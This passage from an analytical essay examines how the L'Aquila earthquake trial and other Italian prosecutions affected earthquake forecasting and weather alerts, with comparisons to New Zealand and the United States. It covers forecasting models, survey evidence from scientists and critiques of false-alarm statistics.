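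Crispi argues that the judges showed only that De Bernardinis could have foreseen that people would feel reassured, whereas manslaughter requires that he could have foreseen the deaths. The judges answered that a strong earthquake could not be ruled out. Crispi objects that this reasoning makes any event foreseeable if nobody can rule it out, even one that science cannot predict. Almost any reassurance an official gives about a natural hazard could then be negligent if harm followed.

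### The Supreme Court

The Supreme Court upheld the appeal verdict on 20 November 2015 and published its reasons in March 2016. *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* (Cavallo, 2016) quotes the two passages that matter most for risk assessors.

The first requires civil protection bodies that inform the public to make their statements as transparent and scientifically correct as possible, in language that is clear, objectively comprehensible and unequivocal. On its face, this forbids vague public statements, and a court applying it strictly could find "an earthquake cannot be excluded" inadequate. "About 1% this week, ten times the usual level" seems much closer to what the judges asked for, although they did not discuss numbers in this passage.

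The second passage protects scientists. The judges wrote that the trial court had tried to put a straitjacket on the process of gaining knowledge, and that a scientist's social responsibility begins where the work becomes public. Under the two passages, an expert who advises an official in private is much safer than one who speaks on television, who is expected to be clear.

The Supreme Court allowed judges deciding causation to use generalizations about how most people behave, provided they tested those generalizations against the facts of each case. Showing that a statement was the kind that might influence somebody was not enough.

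The court also retreated from the standard it had applied to the Sarno landslides, under which officials had to imagine the most destructive course events could take. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, Domenico Notaro (with Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017) welcomes this change but doubts that it goes far enough. He thinks a duty of care that starts from the mere possibility of harm, even when the science is uncertain, still pushes officials to be ultra-cautious.

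De Bernardinis was the only one of the seven whose conviction stood. The state was also liable for compensation because, as Cavallo explains, the courts held that the Prime Minister's office had failed to supervise him. Bertolaso, who had the idea for the reassurance, was acquitted in a separate trial.

The criminal courts had found that some residents stayed inside because of an official's words, but civil courts later put some of the blame on the victims. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila* (2022) reports that a judge assigned victims 30% of the fault in 2022. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) describes a ruling that denied damages to the families of seven students who died in a hall of residence, on the ground that staying indoors had been their own "incautious" choice. Even with a recorded interview and dozens of witnesses,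 it was hard to establish why people had stayed inside.

### What scientists and their critics took from the case

Many scientists saw the prosecution as an attack on their profession. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to Italy's president about the indictment. Enzo Boschi, one of the six experts, wrote in *Science* that he supposed he "should have foreseen the earthquake" to avoid conviction. Thomas Jordan, who chaired an international commission on earthquake forecasting, said scientists were "learning to keep their mouths shut" and warned that the case would "cast a pall" over attempts to improve how the public hears about risk.

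Others disagreed. De Marchi argues that the defendants presented the charge as an attack on the whole scientific community as a communication strategy. The prosecutor in the appeal, Romolo Como, insisted that the case was "not a trial of science", according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila*. On this reading, the case was about telling frightened people they were safe when nobody knew that they were.

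The second reading describes what Billi wrote more accurately. He said explicitly that he was not punishing a failed prediction, and a scientist who concluded from his judgment that one must foresee earthquakes or go to prison had misread it. But even an expert who understood the judgment had good reason to be wary of joining a public panel in 2013. Six scientists had received prison sentences largely because of an interview that somebody else had recorded before their meeting, and a higher court did not find that their science had been sound until two years later.

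This kind of fear does not necessarily make people vaguer. Jordan worried that it would silence scientists, and Notaro expects it to cause excessive caution. According to a document of the Senato della Repubblica, the first judgment made institutions "more careful and more conservative" where lives are at stake, which the document describes as a good thing. If they are right, the case should have led to fewer public statements by scientists and more alarms from officials. How forecasters actually responded is a separate question, because Italy began to change its forecasting practice soon afterwards.

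Pietrucci and Ceccarelli reject both the scientists' complaint and the appeal court's remedy. They don't dispute the legal basis for the acquittals or want scientists in prison, but they object to the idea that an expert's job ends when the analysis is done. Only the experts knew the energy theory was false, and they could have said so when Barberi raised it, when Stati thanked them, or when De Bernardinis spoke to the press. Barberi was at the table for the press conference, and two more of the experts, Mauro Dolce and Gian Michele Calvi, were at the back of the room. Their silent presence made the reassurance look like the Commission's own conclusion. De Bernardinis testified that he would not have spoken as he did if anyone had corrected him.

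The criticism applies less well to the other three scientists, who were not at the press conference and said they had not known about it. But they had been in the meeting, and national newspapers and television carried the reassuring message over the following days.

Pietrucci and Ceccarelli call it perverse for scientists to learn from L'Aquila that they should keep quiet, because keeping quiet had got them into trouble. That was true in 2012 but not after the appeal. The appeal judges held that De Bernardinis alone was to blame for the faulty communication. Barberi said nothing, but if he had interrupted the press conference, he would have become one of the people answerable for the message.

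## Earthquake forecasting after 2012 in Italy, New Zealand and the United States

Every night since 2013, Italian seismologists have calculated how likely earthquakes are over the following week in each square of a grid covering most of the country, but the public cannot see the results. Forecasters in New Zealand and the United States publish theirs, and the American forecasts appear online 20 minutes after the earthquake that prompts them. Italian forecasters still produced precise numbers after the L'Aquila case. The case may be why they don't show those numbers to residents, although there are other explanations.

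### How tremors become a weekly probability

Operational earthquake forecasting means regularly publishing official, updated probabilities of earthquakes over periods of days to years. It is possible because each earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the systems of all three countries. Most of the models in these systems rely on two laws that seismologists found by counting earthquakes.

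The Omori–Utsu law gives the number of aftershocks per day at a time t after an earthquake:

N(t) = k / (t + c)^p

The constant k depends on how many aftershocks the earthquake produces overall. The constant c, usually between a few seconds and a few minutes, keeps the formula from giving an infinite rate at the start. The exponent p is usually about 1, so if the rate is 100 aftershocks a day one day after the earthquake, after ten days it will be about ten a day, and after a hundred days about one a day.

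The Gutenberg–Richter law describes how rare large earthquakes are compared with small ones:

N(M) = 10^(a − bM)

*N(M)* is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude *M*, *a* reflects how active the area is, and *b* is typically close to 1. When *b* is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude.

The best-known clustering model, the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, applies both laws to every recorded earthquake. Any earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more, and any of these may be larger than the first. The model adds the rate of triggered earthquakes to a constant background rate to get n, the expected number of earthquakes of a given size in a given area and period. If the earthquakes are roughly independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n).

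Two weeks after New Zealand's magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of November 2016, forecasters expected 0.53 earthquakes of magnitude 6.0–6.9 in the area over the next seven days, which meant a 41% chance of at least one. They expected a tenth as many of magnitude 7 or more, which meant a 5% chance of at least one. For the next year, they expected 4.1 earthquakes of magnitude 6.0–6.9, less than eight times the number for the first week, because aftershocks become less frequent over time.

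Those probabilities were high because a huge earthquake had just happened. Before a first large earthquake, they are nearly always low. Thomas Jordan, who led the international commission that Italy set up after L'Aquila, points out in the Seismological Society of America's *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014) that probabilities can change by factors of 100 or more. But if the chance of a destructive earthquake near a particular town is 1 in 20,000 in an ordinary week, a series of tremors that raises it a hundredfold brings it to only 0.5%. The models are based only on earlier earthquakes, so they cannot be used to tell that a particular fault is about to slip.

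A mayor can hardly evacuate a town over a 0.5% chance of an earthquake, but if the earthquake comes, that forecast may look like a warning that somebody ignored. Jordan's commission, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, addressed this problem in the summary of its findings, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009). The summary advised Italy to agree in advance which precautions to take at which probabilities, and to justify those thresholds by their costs and benefits.

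It also recommended that Italy's Civil Protection Department "continuously inform the public" using probabilistic forecasts. The commissioners wanted the figures online in quiet times as well as in crises, so that people would get used to seeing them rise and fall. They expected this to reduce unjustified criticism after a disaster. Five years later, Jordan and three colleagues, from Italy, the United States and New Zealand, answered critics who feared panic or fatigue. They accepted that the uncertainties were hard to explain but concluded that "not communicating is hardly an option".

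### Italy's unpublished forecasts

Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV) runs a forecasting system called OEF-Italy. The system updates its forecast every midnight and after every earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more, combining three clustering models and giving more weight to those that have recently forecast best. It divides the country into squares about ten kilometres across, excluding volcanic areas and Sardinia, which has too few recorded earthquakes. For each square, it estimates the probability over the next week of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more, of one of magnitude 5.5 or more, and of each of three levels of shaking. Users can draw a circle or rectangle on a map to see the probability of an earthquake inside it and how that probability has changed since 2009.

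This is close to what residents of L'Aquila wanted to know in March 2009, but only authorised staff have access. Since 2015, INGV has also given the Major Risks Commission forecasts, as maps for its quarterly discussions and as daily reports during important earthquake sequences. In September 2022 the commission decided that conditions were right to start work on a protocol for using them. According to the Civil Protection Department's *Short-term seismic hazard* (2023), joint work with INGV and the regional governments began the following February, on an experimental basis. There is no sign that Italy had opened the system to the public by late 2026.

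The system's developers had expected it to reach a wider audience. In *The establishment of an operational earthquake forecasting system in Italy*, Marzocchi, Lombardi and Casarotti (2014) called the L'Aquila case a "catalyst" for their work and said it illustrated the importance of giving earthquake probabilities to the public. A few months after the seven convictions, *New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi, 2013) discussed operational forecasting as part of an attempt to make seismology better at protecting people and "(possibly) avoiding accusations" like those in the trial. Legal exposure can therefore give scientists a reason to calculate probabilities.

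Mizrahi and colleagues give a legal reason for keeping the results from the public. They describe "a legal system that is unclear on the roles and responsibilities of scientists" as a major obstacle. They write that after L'Aquila, seismologists and decision-makers "now require legal protection before communicating any sort of public statement", especially a forecast.

This is the most direct evidence that legal exposure affects earthquake forecasting in Italy. Marzocchi and others at INGV who have worked on the system's models and tests co-wrote the review, so they are in a position to know. But the review offers no interviews, minutes or refused requests to support the claim, and scientists who would like more legal protection have an interest in making it. "Any sort of public statement" is also too strong, since INGV runs a public blog about current earthquakes. The claim is more believable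 for forecasts, where the review describes continuing meetings with the Civil Protection Department about whether and how to inform the population.

Doubt about the science is one of at least three other possible reasons for the delay. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the system's first ten years. The system did well in almost every test for earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, but it forecast too few during part of the 2016–17 sequence in central Italy, when the network missed many small aftershocks. *Enhancing the Statistical Evaluation of Earthquake Forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) applied new tests to Italian data and found a "substantial lack of calibration" in various models, meaning that the probabilities did not match how often earthquakes happened. A cautious agency could reasonably want to fix these problems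 before the public starts checking the map.

The second is that nobody has settled what people should do with the numbers. The Civil Protection Department describes its work with the regions as the last of three phases Jordan's commission laid out, after research and testing. By that account, Italy is following the plan slowly. But the plan did not require secrecy in the meantime, and the commission listed informing the public among the actions already under way in 2009.

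The third explanation is professional habit. Albarello describes how Italian seismologists, at least when speaking to outsiders, came to deny that any earthquake forecast was possible, until the word "forecasting" became somewhat "impolite". He thinks this answered the wrong question, since the long-term hazard maps behind building codes are forecasts too. Before anyone faced charges over L'Aquila, the experts there had already fallen back on saying that nobody can predict earthquakes.

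When Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, asked Mizrahi why so few countries have forecasting systems, she gave a different list of obstacles: insufficient data, gaps in knowledge, limited resources and a lack of guidance. She did not mention the law. Her answer does not contradict the legal explanation for Italy, because Italy has the data, the models and the staff. The obstacles she listed might explain why a country has no forecasts, but they are much less useful for explaining why Italy makes forecasts every night and does not publish them.

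### What New Zealand and the United States publish

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has issued aftershock forecasts for California since 1989 and for the whole country since 2018. After any earthquake of magnitude 5 or more on US territory, except in Hawaii, it automatically publishes the chance of further shocks over the next day, week, month and year online. Readers can choose a magnitude, see the likely range for the number of shocks and read advice on what to do. The USGS keeps its old forecasts in a public archive, while INGV stores every Italian forecast in an archive that outsiders cannot see.

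GNS Science, the government research institute that monitors New Zealand's earthquakes and volcanoes, has published the country's earthquake forecasts since a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Christchurch in 2010. During a major series of earthquakes, it posts tables of how many more to expect, with ranges and probabilities, along with maps of likely shaking and descriptions of what might happen next.

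New Zealand and the United States show that an official body can publish earthquake probabilities for years. They are an imperfect comparison for Italy because both publish mainly after a large earthquake, when everyone already knows there is danger. The hardest case legally is a run of small tremors with no disaster yet. None of the tremors at L'Aquila before the fatal earthquake reached magnitude 5, so the American system would not have issued an automatic forecast for them under its present rules. Jordan's commission recommended that Italy publish continuously, which neither New Zealand nor the United States does.

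The USGS also restricts its forecasts for large earthquakes abroad. It makes them to help American relief teams and offers them to the local authorities, but publishes the figures only if the country concerned asks. Mizrahi and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast can therefore exist without reaching the people in that country. In such cases, the USGS tries to release at least a description of the risk. The agency publishes freely at home, so the restriction abroad presumably reflects diplomacy more than fear of being sued.

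### The 5% estimate after Kaikōura

GNS Science took a bigger risk after the Kaikōura earthquake by publishing a probability for which it had no tested model. Within ten days of the earthquake, satellite positioning instruments showed widespread slow slip on the boundary between two tectonic plates beneath the North Island. In slow slip, a fault moves over days or weeks without the shaking of an ordinary earthquake. Seismologists worried that the slip might make another very large earthquake more likely. They alerted the civil defence ministry on 25 November and told the public the next day through GNS Science's monitoring website, GeoNet.

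The ministry expected formal advice on the likelihood of another earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or more in central New Zealand, not just a warning that the risk might have gone up. There was very little research to base this on. GNS Science consulted specialists overseas, gathered what evidence it could and held a workshop. Each expert then independently gave a best estimate of the probability over the year from 1 December 2016, with a range that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. GNS Science collected the replies within a day and averaged them, which gave 5%, with a range of 2% to 8%. This was the first such estimate made anywhere for slow slip.

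In January 2017, GeoNet included the 5% in a news story with three scenarios for the next year:

| Scenario | GeoNet's wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks continue to decrease, with none of magnitude 7 or more | Likely | About 70% |
| An earthquake between magnitude 7.0 and 7.8 | Unlikely | About 25% |
| An earthquake larger than the first one | Very unlikely | 5% |

The story explained that the third scenario had become more likely since before the Kaikōura earthquake, partly because of the slow slip.

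The experts' estimate looks reasonable against a rough calculation from the earlier forecast, which expected 0.39 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more over a year. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, that implies about 0.06 of magnitude 7.8 or more, or a chance of roughly 6%. The comparison is inexact because the two areas were not quite the same and the calculation ignores the slow slip.

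The range is less reliable than it looks because averaging the experts' ranges hides disagreement between them. If one expert had estimated 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 2%, and another 15%, with a range of 10% to 20%, the average would be 8%, with a range of about 5% to 11%, which contains neither expert's best estimate. GNS Science updated the figure in late 2017, after another discussion and a more structured exercise. Methods of this kind test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

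No earthquake of that size occurred within the year, as one would expect nineteen times out of twenty. If one had, residents could have complained that officials had called it "very unlikely", and experiments by Jenkins and colleagues suggest that such words damage an expert's credibility more than the number alone does. But GNS Science would also have had a dated estimate, a record of how it made that estimate and proof that it had told the public. Scientists with almost no data can therefore publish a range and say where it came from. It is much less clear that Italian scientists would have felt safe doing the same in 2016.

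### The Whakaari prosecution

The same institute soon faced criminal charges over an eruption in New Zealand. Whakaari, a volcanic island also called White Island, erupted on 9 December 2019 with 47 people on it, and 22 died. A year later, the safety regulator WorkSafe charged 13 individuals and organisations, according to The Border Mail.

WorkSafe brought two charges against GNS Science, and a court dismissed the main one. The other, according to GNS Science's *Whakaari Update* (2023), concerned helicopter pilots who flew its staff to and from the island between April 2016 and 4 December 2019, five days before the eruption. The institute pleaded guilty to a reduced version of this charge in May 2023. The NZ Herald reported that the prosecutor told the court the charge did not relate to the disaster and asked for a fine starting between NZ$150,000 and NZ$250,000. According to Seatrade Cruise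 News, the judge fined the institute NZ$54,000, about a tenth of the fine for the company that ran tours to the island.

The sentencing decision, the District Court of New Zealand's *WorkSafe NZ v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Ltd* (2024), faults the institute (GNS Science) for having no formal process to pass its safety assessments on to the pilots, who waited on the island while the scientists worked. Before its scientists visited the volcano, the institute assessed whether the trip was safe and, if necessary, marked areas that staff had to avoid. These assessments went far beyond the alert levels and bulletins that it published.

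GNS Science held detailed information about a risk and failed to make sure that the people exposed to it were informed. It had not published a number that turned out badly or reassured anyone in public. The legal lesson is to share more, at least with people to whom one owes a duty. GNS Science owed the pilots a duty under workplace safety law because it had hired them, so the case gives little guidance on what a forecaster owes to residents. In *Whakaari update*, its statement on the sentence, GNS Science accepted that it should have exchanged information with helicopter operators in a more structured way.

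There is no clear evidence that the prosecution changed what the institute publishes. It kept issuing earthquake forecasts while the charges were pending. After a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Taupō in November 2022, it released two weekly forecasts as text in a news story, without the tables and maps it had produced for Kaikōura. Mizrahi and colleagues give this as an example of how the institute handles smaller sequences, which suggests that the simpler format was not a response to the charges. A proper test would compare the institute's volcano bulletins from before and after the charges, since those were the publications most closely related to the disaster.

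### What seismologists and volcanologists told researchers

In June 2013, eight months after the first L'Aquila verdict and before the acquittals, social scientists surveyed Italian earthquake researchers online. They received 241 usable questionnaires from the mailing list of a national geophysics group (a 16.4% response rate) and 138 from staff at INGV, where they could not calculate a response rate.

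In the geophysics group, 82% said the verdict had made scientists less willing to give opinions in official settings, as did 93% at INGV. About 70% of respondents thought it had also made scientists less willing to communicate with citizens. At INGV, 73.2% agreed that scientists should give only technical evaluations when politicians need help deciding what to do during a series of earthquakes, as did 58.6% in the geophysics group.

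In the same survey, 67.4% of the geophysics group also agreed that researchers should give an opinion on how to manage the risk, so the last result may not mean that the profession is retreating from advice. The two figures add up to 126%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them agreed with both statements. At INGV, only 38% supported giving such opinions. Its staff were closer to the case, and a former president of the institute was among those convicted, so fear of liability may explain the difference. But INGV staff also deal with the public more often during earthquakes and may have had other reasons to want a clear division of labour.

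The survey has no earlier round to compare with, so it cannot show that anyone's views changed. Because the response rate was low, the respondents may have been mostly people with strong feelings about the trial. They also reported what they thought had happened to scientists in general, which is weaker evidence than a list of invitations they had personally turned down. The results do not show that researchers had started to word their statements more vaguely.

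Bretton, Gottsmann and Christie (2018), in *Hazard communication by volcanologists*, surveyed 33 experienced volcanologists and interviewed 18 of them, starting in July 2014. The volcanologists rated how important various qualities were to their work. Clarity about the likelihood of a volcanic event scored 82% of the maximum, while precision about it scored only 48%, second from the bottom of 42 items. The interviews suggest that the low score for precision reflects a lack of interest in fine distinctions rather than a preference for vague statements. Two of the volcanologists said "Who cares?" about such distinctions, one of them about the difference between a 65% and a 67% chance, and rounding both to "about 65%" would not make a forecast vague. Being honest and candid, even when the news was worrying, came fifth on the list.

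The interviews contain more evidence of scientists keeping to a narrow role. Volcanologists routinely reported on the state of a volcano but only sometimes suggested ways to reduce the risk to people. One said they would usually avoid giving such advice because whoever gives it takes "responsibility for it". Another said legal pressure after L'Aquila had "urged us a lot to write down best practice". A third said people who receive assessments get annoyed by words that scientists add only to cover themselves. Recipients therefore notice some hedges and think them defensive, though we can't tell from one person's remark how common such hedges are.

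Bretton and colleagues accept that their sample was neither large nor representative and may lean towards the English-speaking world. They asked volcanologists what they valued, not what they had written, and most people will say they value candour. The remark about best practice is more useful because it connects the trial to what a group of scientists then did, which was to write things down.

The same pattern appeared years before L'Aquila on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where volcanologists worried about their liability. After 2002 their committee's reports became more formal and carried a disclaimer that decisions about precautions were the government's legal responsibility. *Implications of legal scrutiny processes* (Bretton, Gottsmann and colleagues, 2015) borrows from the political scientist Christopher Hood a list of ways to organize work to avoid blame: shift it to someone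 else, follow a written protocol, or decline to provide the service. None of these requires vague language, and the first two may give scientists a reason to be more explicit.

### Whether the courts caused the restriction

The dates rule out the simplest legal explanation, that the 2012 verdict led Italian scientists to withhold forecasts they would otherwise have published.

| Date | The L'Aquila case | Who received Italian forecasts |
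|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | No charges yet | INGV and the Civil Protection Department |
| May 2012, after earthquakes in Emilia | Trial under way | INGV and the Civil Protection Department |
| 2013 | Seven people sentenced to six years | Authorised staff |
| 2015 | Six scientists acquitted on appeal | The Major Risks Commission as well |
| 2023 | Case over for seven years | Regional governments as well |

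INGV was producing daily forecasts within weeks of the L'Aquila earthquake and was already keeping them internal, so the later verdict could not have caused that restriction. The trial may have discouraged publication in 2012, but the forecasters also had a good reason to be careful, because their two models sometimes produced different forecasts. Access widened after the appeal acquittals, as one would expect if legal exposure had been holding it back, but the system was also passing its tests one by one and would have reached more users over those years anyway.

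An agency may stop issuing forecasts after a fatal earthquake for reasons unrelated to legal liability, as Japan's Meteorological Agency did. It issued aftershock forecasts after 15 earthquakes between 1998 and 2016, using a method that did not allow for a larger earthquake to follow. In April 2016 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto, and one of magnitude 7.3 followed 28 hours later. The agency then stopped giving aftershock forecasts for the first week after a large earthquake because the method was invalid. Worldwide, more than a tenth of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or above between 1980 and 2019 were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 kilometres.

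Legal exposure is a better explanation for why the Italian restriction has lasted. By 2023 the system had ten years of mostly good results and the Major Risks Commission was willing to see it in use, but the forecasts still went only to governments. The L'Aquila rulings left private advice to officials much safer than statements to the public, so this arrangement suits scientists who have read them. Fear of liability is therefore likely to be one reason for the restriction, especially given what Mizrahi and colleagues report, though nobody outside the discussions can say how much it matters compared with doubts about low probabilities.

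The main defensive response in Italy, if it is one, has been to restrict the release of forecasts. There is some evidence that scientists also want a narrower role, and almost none that they have made their wording vaguer. This distinction matters a great deal for deciding what to change, because training seismologists to write more clearly would not give residents access to forecasts that are already clear. The distinction may seem small to people living above an active fault, since they learn even less from a 0.5% forecast kept in a government office than from a public statement that "an earthquake cannot be excluded".

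Keeping the numbers private may also protect officials less than they hope. INGV has stored its forecasts since 2009, so if an earthquake destroys an Italian town in a week when the forecast risk was fifty times its usual level, a prosecutor could ask who had seen that figure and why residents were not told.

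## Over-warning in Italian weather alerts and earthquake alarms

Italian seismologists can keep their probabilities from the public, but weather forecasters have to decide every day whether to issue an alert. A forecaster who fears prosecution over a missed flood can protect herself by over-warning. This is almost the opposite of being vague, because she overstates the danger instead of withholding some of what she believes.

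Over-warning is also easier to catch, at least when the forecaster gives probabilities. If she keeps announcing a 40% chance of flooding when she privately thinks it is 10%, anyone who counts the floods that follow will see that she exaggerates.

A large number of false alarms does not prove that anyone is over-warning, though. A flood can do far more damage than a day of closed roads, so a forecaster might reasonably issue an alert whenever she puts the chance above 20%. Most of her alerts could then be false alarms even though she never exaggerated the risk. To blame the law, one would need evidence that she would have set a higher threshold if she had not faced legal liability.

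### The Vibo Valentia flood and the rise in alerts

In the summer of 2006, more than 200 mm of rain fell within a few hours on a small area around Vibo Valentia, in southern Italy, and four people died. *The legal status of Uncertainty* (Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues, 2011) describes the prosecution that followed. The ten defendants included a senior official of the national Civil Protection Department. Prosecutors accused him of negligently causing floods and landslides by failing to issue an alert for weather whose severity was "predictable and expected".

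Experts found that the weather models had not forecast the storm properly, and that radar and satellite data would have arrived too late to correct them. A judge dismissed the charges in September 2009, more than three years after the flood. Forecasters could expect more such cases, because the models often miss extreme events. Altamura and colleagues cite an estimate that they get 90% of ordinary events right but only 35% of extreme ones. Italy's constitution also obliges prosecutors to act on any apparent crime, and its criminal code treats people who fail to prevent an event as if they had caused it, if they had a legal duty to prevent it.

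Italy's regions gained full power to issue their own weather alerts in September 2005, so 2006 was the first complete year of data. Altamura and colleagues compared the number of alerts with the number of heavy-rain events, defined as events in which at least one rain gauge in Italy recorded 50 mm in an hour. The last column below is the difference between the two counts.

| Year | Alerts | Heavy-rain events | False-alert share | Alerts minus events |
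|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 37% | 20 |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 82% | 40 |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 70% | 56 |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 65% | 85 |

Altamura and colleagues think the prosecution frightened forecasters into issuing more alerts. Under the Italian system, when forecast rain exceeds a set threshold, experts are supposed to judge whether the case warrants an alert. They believed forecasters had begun to skip that judgment and issue an alert whenever forecast rain exceeded the threshold.

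Altamura and colleagues also fear that over-warning could reinforce itself. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care partly by looking at what most professionals do. If most forecasters issue an alert whenever a threshold is reached, a forecaster who uses her judgment and doesn't issue one starts to look negligent, even if her judgment is good. They take this argument from medical law, where writers call it "doctrinal feedback".

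### Problems with the alert figures

The false-alert shares are one minus the ratio of storms to alerts. In 2006 there were 34 storms and 54 alerts, which gives 37%. Altamura and colleagues evidently did not match alerts to storms one by one. Their calculation is right only if every storm had exactly one alert, and the Vibo Valentia storm had none. If ten of the 34 storms in 2006 came without an alert, 30 of the 54 alerts were false, or 56%, and the rise to 65% in 2009 would look much smaller. The calculation could also overstate the share of false alerts, since a storm that crosses three regions might justify three alerts.

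The definition of an event is also narrow. *Il rischio idrogeologico nell'esperienza giudiziaria italiana* (D'Alessandro, 2025) describes almost constant rain of about 10 mm an hour on the day of the 1998 Sarno landslides. Under the 50 mm standard, an alert for one of Italy's worst landslide disasters could have counted as false.

The share of false alerts peaked in 2007 more because of the weather than because of the forecasters. They issued five fewer alerts than in 2006, but there were only nine heavy-rain events. With 34 events, as in 2006, the share would have been 31%, lower than the year before. It fell in both 2008 and 2009, while the prosecution continued for most of that time. Scolobig cites the rise from 37% to 65% as an example of self-protection by emergency managers, but those two figures omit the peak and the later fall.

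The raw counts support the hypothesis better than the percentages do. Between 2006 and 2009 heavy-rain events rose by 35% and alerts by 143%, and the surplus of alerts over events grew every year. The paper itself gives the rise in alerts as 80% in one place and almost threefold in another. Italian forecasters issued many more alerts, but not necessarily because they feared the courts. The regional system was only four months old at the start of 2006, and its staff may have used it more as they became familiar with it. Forecasters who had just missed a fatal flood also had good reason to lower their alert thresholds, even if nobody had been prosecuted.

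It would help to separate these explanations if we knew whether alerts rose faster in regions where officials faced charges than elsewhere, or fell after the judge dismissed the Vibo Valentia case. Altamura and colleagues made neither comparison, and concede that a four-year series "is not robust". Miozzo, Altamura and colleagues (2010), in *Chronicles of recent disasters. Are Agencies and Civil Protections getting sloppy?*, had already extended the claim to France, citing events in the Var region, but gave no figures for either country.

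### Later evidence from the regions and the courts

The CIMA Research Foundation, where Altamura and colleagues worked, later compared the forecasting records of Italian regions over five years. D'Alessandro, a professor of criminal law in Milan, presented results for two regions without naming them.

| Outcome | Cautious region | High-performing region |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 87% |
| False alarm | 61% | 9% |
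| Missed event | 1% | 4% |

D'Alessandro calls this the "paradox of the best". The region with far better forecasts also has more missed events, and prosecutors get involved when an event is missed.

The gap in missed events is smaller than the raw counts suggest. If "correct" means an alert that an event followed, the cautious region had 39 events per 100 entries in its record and missed one (2.6%), while the high-performing region had 91 and missed four (4.4%). Relative to the number of events, the cautious region issued roughly 80 extra false alarms for each missed event it avoided. That trade-off could still benefit an official, because the penalty for a missed event can be much heavier than for a false alarm in the expected-cost model described earlier. It benefits residents only if a missed flood does more harm than 80 false alarms.

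These figures suggest that caution is beneficial, but they do not explain why one region was so cautious. Both regions have the same criminal law, so the law alone cannot explain why one had almost seven times the other's share of false alarms. The difference might be due to better models, easier terrain, different management or a recent prosecution nearby.

The years since 2009 should offer a much better test than the original four because prosecutions have become far more common. D'Alessandro counts 11 criminal proceedings over floods, landslides, wind and earthquakes from 1994 to 2008, and 174 from 2009 to 2024. Some of that growth may be an artefact, since CIMA only started building the database in 2010 and older cases are harder to find. But if fear of prosecution drives alerts, the false-alarm rate should have risen well above its 2009 level. Extending the old series to the present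 would show whether it did.

Fondazione CIMA's *WikiProcessi Report 2025* (2026) puts convictions at less than 7% of these cases. A forecaster who knows this might still be afraid, because she can lose years of work and her reputation to an investigation even if a judge eventually clears her, as the Vibo Valentia defendants found. D'Alessandro also argues that merely undergoing criminal proceedings is a punishment.

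The convictions that do occur suggest that forecasters have another reason to issue alerts, because an alert shifts much of the legal risk to someone else. Before the Genoa flood of November 2011, the regional civil protection service had declared its highest level of alert. The city left its schools open and told the head teachers nothing, and six people died, including two children. The courts convicted the mayor and other city officials. According to D'Alessandro's summary, the Supreme Court's view was that prevention had failed even though the forecasting had worked.

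A court in Livorno reasoned similarly about a 2017 flood, according to Fondazione CIMA's *WikiProcessi Report 2024* (2025). It sentenced the mayor to three years in prison for failing to warn residents and coordinate the response. The defence argued that his responsibility began when municipal staff reported the first serious damage. The judge held that it began earlier, when he received news of a situation that could cause serious and widespread harm, and found that the effects were foreseeable from the regional weather bulletins. But in October 2024 a judge dropped the case against 14 people over alleged delays in raising the alarm before the 2022 Marche flood, which killed 13.

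A mayor who receives an alert therefore has a legal reason to act on it, and more alerts mean more days on which he has to decide what to do. When schools and roads close for a false alarm, parents and shopkeepers complain to him, not to the regional forecaster. The lower courts in the Genoa case thought the city had put minimizing this kind of disruption ahead of public safety. The Supreme Court accepted the decision to keep the schools open, but faulted the officials for having no system ready to act in the areas likely to flood.

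The Supreme Court has also moved further from the worst-case standard of foresight that it set in the Sarno case. D'Alessandro lists nine later decisions that relied on that standard, nearly always to convict, but in the Genoa case the court limited it to what was reasonably foreseeable. For example, officials should foresee that a stream that often floods might spread further than before, but they need not plan for it to cover the whole city. In its 2025 ruling on the avalanche that killed 29 people at the Rigopiano hotel, the court added that foreseeability means more than "material possibility". If over-warning is a response to the law, it should decrease as officials come to trust these rulings.

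D'Alessandro, Maurizio Catino, Luca Ferraris and Marco Pelissero edited a 2026 book on the same theme, *Natural Disasters and Legal Responsibility*. CIMA Research Foundation's announcement of the book, *Natural disasters and criminal liability* (2026), warns that relying too heavily on prosecution may lead civil protection staff to favour "extremely precautionary scenarios". It says the foundation's own research has helped document this effect, but gives no new measurements.

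Nearly all the statistics about Italian over-warning come from one foundation. Ferraris, its president, co-wrote the 2011 paper. The Civil Protection Department, whose staff are among those facing prosecution, partly funded that paper and owns the database of trials. The people who collected the numbers therefore had a reason to look for harm done by the courts, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

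### The Garfagnana alarms of 1985 and 2013

In January 2013, three months after the first L'Aquila verdict, small tremors shook Garfagnana, a part of Tuscany where a magnitude 6.5 earthquake had struck in 1920. The BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) reports that on the night of 31 January, local authorities advised thousands of people to sleep in their cars or in schools, and staff evacuated hospitals and care homes. No large earthquake came, and everyone went home the next day.

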